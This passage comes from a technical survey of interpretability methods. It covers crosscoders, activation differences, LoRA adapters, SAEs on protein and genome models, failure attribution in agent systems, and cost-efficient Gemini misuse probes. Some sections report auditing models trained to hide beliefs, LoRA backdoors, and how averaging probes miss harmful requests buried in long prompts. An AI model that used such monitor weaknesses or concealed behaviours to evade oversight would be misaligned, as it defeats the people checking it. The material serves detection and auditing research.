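Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model, which shifted the chat model's predictions away from normal. Using the crosscoder's features for the chat model instead closed 59% of this gap over whole responses and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens. They then ranked 3,176 of the BatchTopK features by the length score. Near the start of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%, so without the penalty the score helps identify the features that affect behaviour most.

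The crosscoder still missed a lot. Over whole responses, all its features together closed slightly less of the gap than the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct. The experiments also covered only the middle layer of each model.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that helps with a related problem, deciding whether fine-tuning caused a feature. Researchers continue training the base model's SAE in stages, first on the base model with the new data, then on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new data. If a feature changes when only the model has changed, the new data can't be the reason.

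### Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

A simpler method subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the same text:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged this difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web passages. They decoded the average into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. On unrelated text, its difference decoded to words such as "culinary", and steering made it write about cakes when the prompt asked for something else.

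The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained each one for a narrow purpose, such as treating a false claim as true, giving bad medical advice or hiding a word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out each model's purpose, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 (broad purpose) | Grade of at least 4 (specific details) |
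|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models only | 39% | 1% |

The group suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the base model's values along the direction in which the two differed. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

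This makes the 91% less impressive. When the researchers added one unrelated passage for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of the two, the agent no longer averaged above 2 for any model. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained test models are poor stand-ins for real products. These models are still useful for checking whether a method works at all, but success on them is weak evidence that the method would find a hidden behaviour in a commercial assistant.

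### Harder tests in 2026

A crosscoder has particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning. It can use only a limited number of features at a time, and features that are common to both models reduce its error more than a rare change does. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a term to the loss:

extra loss = ‖δ − (D(fine-tuned) − D(base)) · z‖²

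The matrices D hold the features' directions in the two models, and z contains only the activations of the reserved features. The group also trained on answers written by both models, so that the text would show their differences. On ten test models, the method outperformed other SAE-based methods and performed as well as activation differences. But most of these models are of the same narrow kinds as the 33 above, so the same objection applies.

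In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models whose training data included unrelated text. Their method uses only the models' outputs. It runs the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 1,000 ordinary passages and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then counts how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. The method found more relevant words than a method based on activation differences at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

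They also examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and the full list related to at least a third of the beliefs. Names of colours also appeared when they used Spanish passages, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

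An auditor would learn less from such a list than this suggests, because Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs and could check the list against them. An auditor could not tell from the token "JavaScript" that the belief concerned semicolons. Still, comparing outputs alone gave better clues than comparing activations. Researchers may not need to look inside a model first to find out what it has learned, although they would have to do so to explain how the new behaviour works.

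Methods that describe activations in words have not outperformed simpler ones either. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared several methods on three models trained on harmful advice. The average grade was 3.55 out of 5 for activation differences, 2.67 for their own tool and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. Their tool's descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing.

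### Adapters

Many developers fine-tune with an adapter and leave the original weights alone. The most common kind, *LoRA*, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The *rank* r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has only 10,000.

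Low-rank adapters (LoRAs) can make the change from fine-tuning much easier to study. A rank-1 adapter measures the input along one direction, then adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to that measurement. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained rank-1 adapters for every projection matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapters recovered most of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning benchmarks. A sparse autoencoder trained on their activations found interpretable features, such as mathematical operators and words that introduce the next step. Removing groups of adapters showed that those in the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of the effect.

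*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out, though, that activations may change along many more than r directions. A single adapter can write only along the r directions in B, but a model usually has adapters in many layers, and later layers transform what the earlier ones add.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) proposes sparse adapters that are easier to include in circuits. It also describes a study of backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) that developers had added with LoRA. Removing about 3% of the attention heads cut one backdoor's success by over 90%, but this did not work consistently or for other types of backdoor. A small change to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism.

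### A protein model

Fine-tuned language models still mostly process text that people can read. Protein language models process chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters, and learn to predict hidden letters from the rest of the chain. Few people can tell from such a string what any part of the protein does.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used 5 million proteins to train SAEs on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. The SAEs expanded each layer's 320 dimensions to 10,240 features. Simon and Zou then compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked parts of proteins such as binding sites.

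For this comparison, the standard F1 score would understate how well some features detect a region. One feature responds to two particular amino acids in a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never responds anywhere else, so its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the region's amino acids. Its F1 score would be 0.02, although it detects the region perfectly. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature responded anywhere in it, which raises the score to 1. They treated an F1 score above 0.5 as a match.

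| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features after shuffling ESM-2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Share of the layer | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The SAEs had 32 times as many chances to find a match, so comparing shares is fairer than comparing counts. The number of concepts is stronger evidence that SAEs reveal more than neurons do. SAEs trained on the shuffled control model still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, so such features are weak evidence of what ESM-2 has learned.

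Simon and Zou tested whether features influence a model's predictions, using collagen-like proteins, in which the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. When they increased three features for this pattern at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Changing features for glycine in general affected only the prediction at the changed position. This shows that the periodic features influence predictions, but not that the features for binding sites do.

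Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) matched more concepts when the protein model was larger. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used dictionaries of equal size on two versions of ESM-2. Features from the 3-billion-parameter version matched 233 of 476 concepts, while those from the 8-million-parameter version matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. The larger model presumably represents more biology for an SAE to find. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that feature activations from a 6-billion-parameter model are public for 6.8 billion proteins.

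### A genome model

Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The Arc Institute, which built the model, worked with the interpretability company Goodfire to train BatchTopK SAEs on layer 26. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that many features matched known biological concepts. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows such features across 100 bacterial genomes. It says researchers can use them to control the DNA a model generates, but gives no success rate.

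Mukherjee's *Contrastive feature search* explains how the Evo 2 team labelled features. The team started with a known concept and searched for a feature that separates sequences with the concept from sequences without it, rather than starting with a feature's strongest examples. This method avoids interpreting strings of DNA, but it can find only the concepts that someone thinks to look for.

One such feature responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested it on other genomes. The feature responded cleanly to prophages in some of them, but in others it was noisy or responded elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 for this purpose. That is a good result for a single feature from an SAE that received no labels. The variation between genomes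 also shows that a feature's label can be unreliable for a particular genome even if it is right on average.

### Robot models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Research on their internal features is recent and includes *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026).

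*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares its steering method against an SAE baseline. For this baseline, it trains a separate SAE for each task and compares the features' average activations in two contrasting sets of data. It discards features that rarely activate or are similarly active in both sets, combines the rest into one direction and adds that direction to the model's activations at several strengths.

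This procedure does not name features, which is convenient because robot features may be hard to name. A feature that is active whenever the gripper closes on a cup could represent the cup, the position of the arm or the stage of the task, which usually occur together in recordings. Researchers can still measure whether steering helps the robot complete a task, but an improvement would not tell them which of these the feature represents.

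### Features with no known label

Anyone who reads French can check a feature for French text, but researchers check features in protein language models against reference databases, which are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 entries in 2025. InterPLM matched fewer than 20% of its features to concepts from the Swiss-Prot protein database. The rest might be real patterns that biologists have not recorded, regularities in the training data with no biological importance, or artefacts of the sparse autoencoder.

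Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features from example proteins and their database entries. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Many unlabelled features therefore respond to a consistent pattern, which makes them less likely to be noise, although the pattern may not be biologically important.

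Some apparent errors turned out to be missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated one feature shared a label, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the exception also contained the labelled pattern. Another feature's activations pointed to binding sites in proteins where no database lists any, but confirming those sites would require further work.

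Laboratory measurements can provide a check that doesn't depend on existing labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with experiments that measured the effects of mutations. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. Most features of ordinary text have no equally objective test, so specialised models can be easier to study in this respect.

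Experts still have to interpret the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a specialised model. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied an SAE to a protein model fine-tuned to predict how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some features matched known causes of stability, and others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to it. The researchers worked out the features' meanings largely by hand.

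As with probes, matching a feature to a database or an experiment doesn't show that the model uses it. *From conservation scores to language models* gives the same warning about attention, which in protein models often links amino acids that are close together in the folded protein.

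## Systems built from several models, tools and retrieved text

Researchers can study each model in a system with the methods described so far, but some failures arise from how the models, tools and retrieved text interact.

### A wrong answer without a faulty model

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease that ends on 30 June and asks for the last day on which they can give notice. The law used to require one month's notice but now requires two, so the right answer is 30 April. The request passes through five parts besides the model that answers it:

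| Part | What it does | What the answering model's activations leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Picks a cheap model because the question is short | Why the router picked this model, and what a larger one would have answered |
| Search engine | Finds two pages on notice periods and supplies the higher-ranked one, which is out of date | Why the current page ranked lower |
| Calendar tool | Works out that one month before 30 June is 30 May | How the tool calculated the date |
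| Checking agent | Compares the answer with the page and approves it | Everything in the check, which runs on a different network |
| Monitor | Looks for signs of misuse and finds none | What the monitor looks for, and whether it would notice a factual error |

The assistant answers 30 May, which is a month too late, although every model worked as designed. Even an entirely accurate attribution graph of the answering model would trace the answer back to the words "one month" on the page, but would not show that the law had changed.

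To find the cause, an engineer needs a record of what each part received and produced. They can then swap the old page for the current one, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes to 30 April. This applies the idea of activation patching to the whole system.

### Which passages produced the answer

*Context attribution* measures how much each part of the supplied text contributed to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the text and calculate how probable the original answer is each time. They then fit a formula that predicts this probability, p, from the sentences that remain:

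log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ · vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 with sentences A and B, 3 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 0 with neither. The formula then fits exactly, with a score of 3 for A and 1 for B.

An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most scores to zero and needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would take 98. With 32 runs, ContextCite generally matched or outperformed both removing one sentence at a time and simpler methods based on attention or text similarity. Removing random sets of sentences also helps when two pages state the same rule, because removing either page alone would change little, much as later layers compensated for a missing block in hybrid models.

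Running the model 32 more times for every answer still takes a lot of compute. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore use removals only once, to learn how much to rely on each attention head. After that, a sentence's score is a weighted sum of the attention it receives. This was about as accurate as repeating the removals for every answer, and several times more efficient. But the method needs attention weights, which recurrent layers don't compute. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead studies how few runs are enough to estimate the effect of removing each passage.

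In the tenancy example, these methods would probably help an engineer by pointing to the outdated page, but they would not show that the page is wrong. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and suggest that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that caused it don't support it. They found that a model judged its own answers more accurately when given only the highest-scoring sources than when given the full text. But the outdated page both caused and supports the answer "30 May", so the answer would pass this check.

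### Retrieved or memorised

If the model had also learned the old rule in training, removing the page would leave the answer unchanged, so the page would get a low score and be harder to identify.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions accompanied by six passages, three from that set and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed which passages four attribution methods ranked highest. They also adapted the methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage as already learned or new. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

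The labels only record where each passage came from, so this test doesn't quite measure which source the model used. A model can read a passage whose content it already learned. Replacing a passage is more informative than removing it. If the answer changes to 30 April when the engineer supplies the current page, the model is following the page. If it stays at 30 May, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training.

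*ReDeEP* (2024) uses measurements from inside the model to distinguish the influence of the supplied text from that of memorised knowledge. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), it measures how much attention certain heads that copy information give to the supplied text. It also measures how much the feed-forward blocks change the model's next-word predictions, which it treats as the influence of memorised knowledge. Little attention to the text and large changes from the feed-forward blocks suggest a hallucination. In three language models, ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied texts. A more general classifier trained on the model's activations did about as well, so detecting these errors may not require separating the two sources.

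*FACTUM* (2026), which looks for false citations, criticises the first measurement because it covers the whole prompt, including the developer's instructions and the user's question. It criticises the second because it relies on the logit lens, which can misread the residual stream. *InterpDetect* (2025) keeps the distinction between retrieved and memorised knowledge, but proposes a detector meant to be more practical to deploy.

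ReDeEP also treats the supplied text as correct, so it would probably not flag 30 May, which follows from the page. If the model had learned the new law in training and answered 30 April, ReDeEP might flag that correct answer as a hallucination.

### Which agent failed, and when

*Failure attribution* means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The standard benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failures, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-designed teams. The hand-designed teams are harder to diagnose, partly because their runs average 29 steps instead of 9.

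The first methods found the right step in 25.5% of failures in the generated teams and 8.8% in the hand-designed ones. By August 2026, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues had reached 55.2% and 29.3% in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They use one AI agent to turn the log into a graph of how later steps reused earlier work, and a second to follow the links backwards from the visible error and check them against the log.

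| What Claude Opus 5 received | Right step, generated teams |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Log grouped by agent | 48.8% |
| Finished graph, read in one go | 50.4% |
| Finished graph, explored step by step | 55.2% |

How the model reads the log therefore matters, although the samples are small. The previous best score was 51.6%, so the improvement amounts to about four more failures diagnosed correctly. On the hand-designed teams, the method only tied with two earlier methods. It found the right agent in 71.2% and 63.8% of cases, but this is easier than finding the right step.

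Incomplete records explain some of the difficulty. Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records. An agent that searched these records found the step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when the researchers hid the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the score to 33%. In all three tests, the agent also knew the correct answer to the original task.

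The label can depend on a convention. Chen and colleagues assign an error to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch it. In the tenancy example, they would blame the checking agent if it had been instructed to confirm that the law was current, and otherwise an earlier step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead evaluates methods from several perspectives, since people can reasonably disagree about where a run went wrong.

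*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failures, avoids much of this ambiguity. Its developers insert one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). Methods for finding the error already score almost perfectly on single-agent runs, according to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026). But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so these scores don't necessarily carry over to real failures.

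Some methods for locating an agent's failure can also score well without using the content of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was correct 67–96% of the time on their data. In most of these runs, the agent had given up, and the label marks where it stopped. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made success impossible. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the run's content.

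The activations of a model that reads the log can also help locate the error. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of seven small open models. On a test set from the generated teams, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, but a probe on its activations found it 48% of the time. Opus 5 reached 51% when asked directly. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so some of the gap could come from learning where the labelled errors tend to occur. The probes also use activations from the model that reads the log, so they don't explain what happened inside the agents that failed.

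### Detecting failed runs from an agent's activations

Agent failures can be hard to diagnose because people may not notice them when they happen. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can fail without an error message, and that the effects of a bad decision may only appear many steps later.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for such failures in the activations of agents that handled customer requests. They measured how far the activations at each step were from those in successful runs:

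distance = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h is the agent's activation vector, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each dimension in successful runs, and d is the number of dimensions. A run's score is its largest distance at any step. The score separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for a similar comparison of the text. The gain over simply counting the steps, which reached 0.716, was smaller. On failures without tool errors, the score's AUC fell to 0.624.

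Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, whereas a useful product would succeed on most runs. When failures are rare, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms, so Naagarajan and Streif suggest using the score to decide which runs people should review first.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes to check whether users are asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second, equally capable model read every request could double the cost of running the system. A probe adds very little to that cost because it uses activations Gemini has already computed.

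The main problem was the length of real requests. The group trained its probes on short prompts, but users can submit whole collections of code, and most of the long test prompts contained hundreds of thousands of tokens. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose it gives +10 to each of 100 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to each of the other 999,900 tokens in the prompt. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

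Taking the highest-scoring token instead avoids this dilution, but a million harmless tokens then offer a million chances of a false alarm. The group's selected design is a compromise. It calculates an average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼ · sⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Each sum covers the ten tokens in a window, sⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is a learned weight for its importance.

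| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, changed after training to use the highest token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
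| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The linear probe missed nearly every harmful long prompt but had an overall error of only 6.2%, because the overall error covers nine kinds of test data and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer who looked only at the overall error could easily overlook this failure.

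Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe was almost as accurate despite being trained only on short prompts. It was still less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations with several turns, so the new design did not handle every difference between training and real use.

Kramár and colleagues estimated that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. They also tested combinations in which the probe decided clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Training a probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the simplest probe to the best design lowered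 it by about 4.

These probes sort requests into two classes, but they do not show how Gemini would carry out a request or whether its answer would be correct. Each probe also depends on the activations of a particular model. If a router can send requests to three models, the developer needs a probe and threshold suited to each.

### What closed interfaces hide

Google can build such probes because it has access to Gemini's activations. Outside researchers who use a commercial model through its interface usually receive only its text, sometimes with citations or the probabilities of some tokens, so they can't use probes, ReDeEP or attribution from attention weights. Zheng and colleagues could only prompt the closed models in their study, so nobody outside the companies knows whether probes on GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 would find the failing step more often than the models' own answers do.

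ContextCite needs less access, but it still needs the probability of a fixed answer after each removal. If an interface returns only text, a researcher could estimate that probability by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it gives that answer. With 100 runs for each of 32 removals, this would take 3,200 runs instead of 32. It would also work only for short answers that the model is likely to repeat word for word.

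Other limits affect the experiment itself. Bakish and colleagues could not adjust the randomness of Opus 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs. A content filter blocked one of the logs they gave to Opus 5, leaving 125 of the 126 failures to test. They knew about the filter, but a router that switches models between two runs could change the results without researchers knowing.

An outsider may also be unable to see the developer's instructions, the pages the search engine returned or the checking agent's report. The drop from 30% to 17% in Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much these records matter. In the tenancy example, an outsider could look up the law and see that 30 May is wrong, but could not tell whether the model had relied on an old page or on its training. A list of the retrieved pages and their dates would probably help more than access to the model's activations.

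## The cost of rebuilding tools for each model

When a developer replaces one model in a system, researchers studying it can lose many of their tools. The methods usually still apply, but a feature dictionary, whether an SAE or a transcoder, normally describes a single layer of one model version.

### Why dictionaries don't transfer

Training starts from random weights, so two models can learn the same concept but store it along different directions. Suppose model A represents French along (1,0) and legal text along (0,1), while model B represents French along (0.6,0.8). A French passage might produce the activation (3,4) in B, which A's dictionary would decompose into 3 units of French and 4 of legal text. If one model's activations have 2,560 dimensions and the other's have 4,096, the dictionary won't run at all.

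Models from the same family have this problem too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and looked for a feature that makes a model refuse requests. They chose feature 10,661 in layer 18 of the 1.7B model and feature 6,848 in layer 19 of the 4B model. As a side effect, strengthening the feature raised refusals on one set of harmless requests from 4% to 10% in the smaller model and from 3% to 52% in the larger one.

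Training settings that work for one model may not work for another either. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) used a sparsity penalty weight of 0.01 in SAEs for four models, but Gemma 4 26B needed 3 and gpt-oss-20b needed 300 or 700 because their activations are larger.

Closely related models are a partial exception to the need for new tools, since many SAEs still work after a model is fine-tuned. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained SAEs on Google's base Gemma 3 models, then trained those SAEs further on conversations to get versions for the chat models.

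### What researchers have to repeat

For an unrelated model, researchers have to:

- write or adapt code that reads activations at the right places
- run the model on a large amount of data to collect those activations
- train a dictionary for each layer they want to study
- find examples that activate each feature, and label it
- check the reconstructions, the labels and the effects of changing features.

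Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma-3-4B gets from a picture to an answer. They had to extend three existing software packages to support the model, and training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

Labelling every feature could take far more computing time. At the group's rate of 20 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, finding examples for all 5.6 million would take about 111,000 GPU-hours, over 200 times as many as the training. The real figure would probably be lower, because one pass over the data can collect examples for many features at once. Writing the labels adds further expense. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) note in *Group-SAE* that interpreting features can cost thousands of dollars even with automated methods.

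Validation is hard to standardise because, as McDougall and colleagues point out, researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Results also vary between layers of the same model. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, noticeably less well in the next few, and then better again with depth. Checking one layer therefore gives little information about the others.

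### The size of the Gemma transcoders

A transcoder has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix. If the stream has d dimensions and the transcoder has c times as many features, each matrix has c · d² weights. For a model with L layers, ignoring the small bias terms, the total is

weights = 2 · c · d² · L

Yang and colleagues tried three values of c, and their training settings list c = 64. With d = 2,560 and L = 34, the sizes are:

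| c | Features per layer | Weights per layer | Weights in all 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81,920 | 419 million | 14.3 billion |
| 64 (listed setting) | 163,840 | 839 million | 28.5 billion |
| 128 | 327,680 | 1.68 billion | 57.0 billion |

Together, the transcoders are therefore about seven times as large as the 4-billion-parameter model they help explain. At two bytes per weight, they take up 57 gigabytes, compared with about 8 for the model. Each has 16 features for every neuron in the block it imitates.

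This ratio isn't much better for larger models. The weights in a transformer's own layers also grow roughly with d² · L, so at the same c the transcoders stay several times larger than the model. Using fewer features or covering fewer layers reduces the transcoders' total size but leaves more of the model unexplained.

### Public collections

Few groups have the resources to do all this for every model, so many rely on dictionaries that others have released. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with two sizes at each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. Based on their dimensions, the dictionaries contain about 172 billion weights in total, over 20 times as many as the model.

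Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing Gemma Scope 2 involved training over 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the first Gemma Scope needed about a fifth of that storage, and about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B.

The largest SAE release for Qwen models is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It has 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven models, including mixture-of-experts models. The SAEs are trained only on the residual stream, so they don't separate what attention and feed-forward blocks contribute.

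| Collection | Models | Places covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Four in every layer | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Five Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | Four in every layer | 16,000 or 256,000, and up to 1 million in four layers |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | One in every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
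| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Three in every layer, but only one in the first nine layers of the 8B model | 16,000 or 65,000 |

Researchers still duplicate work. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs trained from scratch for two Qwen3 models, four months before Qwen-Scope appeared. Another group at Alibaba used 14 H20 GPUs to build Qwen3-Instruct SAE at about the same time as Qwen-Scope. The two collections overlap only partly because Qwen3-Instruct SAE covers the chat versions of Qwen3 instead of the base versions. Its training data are public, and the group promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

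Coverage is much thinner for models with more than 100 billion parameters. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The repository's name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, suggests that they cover only layer 37. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* explains that Goodfire used its own software to run the model at this scale. The company also published databases of the examples that activate each feature most, because most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run.

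Even with an SAE for R1, familiar methods did not always work. Researchers usually steer a model from the first token of its response, but this failed on R1, so Goodfire had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When Goodfire steered some features too strongly, R1 also returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen either effect in models without this kind of reasoning, but it had not yet studied the effects systematically.

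### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so one SAE may work for several of them. Ghilardi and colleagues measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers, group the closest layers and train one SAE per group. At each training step, they draw activations from a random layer in the group.

If A is the cost of collecting activations, T is the cost of training one SAE, L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups, then

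saving = 1 − (A + G · T) / (A + L · T)

Suppose a model has 12 layers in 6 groups, and collecting activations takes twice as much compute as training one SAE. Training one SAE per group instead of one per layer saves 1 − (2 + 6) / (2 + 12), or 43%, of the compute. Halving the number of SAEs saves less than half the compute because the model still has to process all the text.

Sharing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) between layers cut the computation needed for training by up to 50% on three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, with a slight loss of reconstruction quality. It also leaves fewer features to label. On the largest model, replacing a layer's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for smaller SAEs trained on every layer with the same total computation.

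Most of this advantage seems to come from sharing a dictionary across layers, and measuring the angles contributed little. Groups of evenly spaced layers raised the loss by 6.6% on the largest model. On the smallest, they raised it by 5.4%, compared with 6.0% for groups based on angles. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, caution that comparisons of shared dictionaries still have to establish what structure the dictionaries preserve across layers. A shared dictionary could easily lose a feature that exists in only one layer of its group.

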